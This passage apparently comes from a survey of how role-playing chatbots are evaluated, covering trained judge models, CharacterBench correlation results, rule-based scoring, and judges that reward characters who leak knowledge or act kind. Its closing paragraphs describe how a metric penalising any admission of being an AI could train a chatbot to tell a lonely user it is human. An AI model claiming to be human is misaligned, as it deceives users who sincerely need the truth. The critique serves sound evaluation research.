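Researchers can also train a judge model to imitate human ratings. CharacterEval, a 2024 Chinese benchmark with 77 fictional characters and 13 dimensions, uses such a judge. Peng and Chen used its scales in their experiment with hidden names. Ahn and colleagues note that scores from these judges match human ratings more closely than GPT-4's do, but that it was unclear whether the judges would work on characters outside their training data.

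Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *CHARACTERBENCH* with a much larger collection of 22,859 rated replies for 3,956 characters, including celebrities and everyday people as well as fictional characters. The 11 dimensions cover memory, knowledge, persona, emotion, morality and believability. Many replies reveal nothing about a given dimension, so the researchers wrote questions to draw out the relevant behaviour, such as asking a character from seventeenth-century England about computers. Two people rated each reply, and a third helped settle disagreements.

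The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2 7B, on most of these ratings. Where possible, they also gave it an answer key, such as the fact that the character lives in the seventeenth century. The table shows how closely its ratings and GPT-4o's correlated with human ratings on the Chinese version. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| What the judge rates | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with key | Trained judge without key | Trained judge with key |
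|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the conversation | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Respect for the knowledge boundary | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Average of all dimensions | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The key made no difference to GPT-4o on factual accuracy, probably because those questions cover celebrities it already had information about. The key helped GPT-4o more on the knowledge boundary. The small trained judge depended on the key much more, and without it was worse than GPT-4o at judging memory and facts. Agreement with people was weaker for qualities with no key. The trained judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for how human a reply seemed and 0.58 for how engaging it was.

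In English, the trained judge's average correlation was 0.64. It did as well on characters absent from its training data as on those in it, which addresses the doubt about CharacterEval. However, the same seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote the replies for both training and testing, so the results don't show whether the judge would rate newer models as accurately.

The researchers also had ten people talk to ten models and rate them, then compared the resulting ranking with those from three benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.73 for CharacterBench, 0.38 for SocialBench, which uses multiple-choice questions, and 0.21 for CharacterEval. CharacterEval's training data includes human ratings, but these evidently don't guarantee a good ranking. However, the researchers created CharacterBench themselves, and with only ten models, a few changes of position could alter these figures considerably.

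The researchers also used the trained judge to pick better and worse replies, then trained a six-billion-parameter chatbot to favour the better ones. People preferred the new version in 42.2% of comparisons and the original in 34.3%, with ties in the rest. The gain is modest, but it is further evidence for the judge's scores because people, not the judge, compared the two versions.

### Rules and multiple choice

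Scoring by fixed rules avoids the judge's changing opinions, but simple rules work well only for narrow tests. Zhang's program for detecting leaked secrets agreed with human readers on almost every reply because the secrets came from a short list of objects and places. Rouge-L can score any text, but it can rate a false sentence above a correct paraphrase.

AlignScore, a classifier that checks whether a text agrees with a reference, is more flexible. Ahn and colleagues used it to compare each reply with a sample answer. Both AlignScore and their judge gave all four models higher scores with Narrative-Experts. When the search was limited to earlier passages, the judge gave every model a higher average than with no search, but AlignScore gave three of the four a slightly lower one. Li and colleagues used AlignScore to judge personality, which it wasn't designed to recognise, and it scored 53.6%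 on the easier set, where guessing would score 50%.

Multiple-choice tests are trivial to mark, but they don't measure whether a model can write in a character's voice, because it only picks from ready-made lines, such as a flat "I cannot answer that question" for Shakespeare. They are also sensitive to the layout of the prompt, as are tests with free replies.

### Higher ratings for characters who know too much

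A judge can apply a scale consistently and still reward the wrong behaviour. The next table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo passed TimeChara's questions about the future, and its average personality rating across all questions.

| Help given to GPT-4 Turbo | Future questions passed | Personality rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the whole book | 33.5% | 6.55 |
| None | 46.5% | 6.44 |
| Search of earlier passages only | 50.0% | 6.47 |
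| Narrative-Experts | 92.5% | 6.27 |

The version that revealed the most had the highest personality rating, and the one that revealed the least had the lowest. As Ahn and colleagues suspected, the judge seems to give higher ratings to characters who reveal everything. Its instructions for rating personality may be part of the reason. They describe the character's personality but omit the label showing what the character knows, so the judge has little basis for lowering the rating of a vivid answer that reveals something the character shouldn't know.

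The differences are small but not easily explained by chance, and leaks can't account for all of them. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo four worked examples, its personality rating fell to 6.35 even though it passed about as many future questions as before. A better test would have the judge rate pairs of equally long, equally lively replies that differ only in whether they contain a leak.

*FURINA* reports a similar conflict across a wide range of models. Models with better role-play scores tended to hallucinate more, and reasoning before answering increased both the scores and the hallucination. A ranking based only on role-play quality could therefore favour models that are less reliable about what their characters know.

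### Extra credit for kindness

*CHARACTERBENCH* rewards some behaviour that would be wrong for many characters. One of its two morality scores measures whether a reply upholds good morals even when the character is described as immoral. A considerate Joffrey Baratheon would do well on this score but badly on Moral RolePlay, where he is supposed to be cruel. *CHARACTERBENCH* also scores how well characters recognise and soothe the user's feelings and how well they manage their own.

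These are sensible things to want from a companion app, but a lighthouse keeper who has no patience with other people's troubles should get a low empathy score. Including that score in an overall role-play average favors models that turn every character into a kind, composed listener, much like the default assistant. A fall in empathy after role-play training, as in the ERABAL experiment, may therefore be a fault in one character and an improvement in another.

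### Admitting to being an AI

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested long conversations and marked characters down for mentioning being a language model. That is reasonable if Gaston announces that he is an AI while boasting about his hunting trophies. But someone who has talked to a lighthouse keeper character every evening for months might sincerely ask whether there is a real person on the other end. "No, I'm an AI" is true, and the user may badly need to know it, but that answer would lose points on a scale that penalises every such mention, and "Of course I'm real" would not.

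The same words can also be part of the fiction. A user playing a ghost hunter might ask the keeper whether he is really alive, and an answer about language models would spoil the scene. To tell the two cases apart, a judge needs the rest of the conversation and an instruction that a sincere question takes priority over the role. A metric that only counts phrases such as "As an AI" has neither, so it records an honest answer as a sign of persona drift.

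Researchers could handle this with an answer key, as TimeChara does for knowledge. They would mark in advance which questions are sincere, require truthful answers to those, and score those answers separately from staying in character. The chatbot playing the keeper could then say that it is a chatbot and, if the user wishes, return to the role without losing points for either.

The wording of the scale matters even more when developers use the score for training. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, used a judge to reward consistency. If a similar judge also penalised every admission of being an AI, the training could teach a chatbot to tell a lonely user that it is human.
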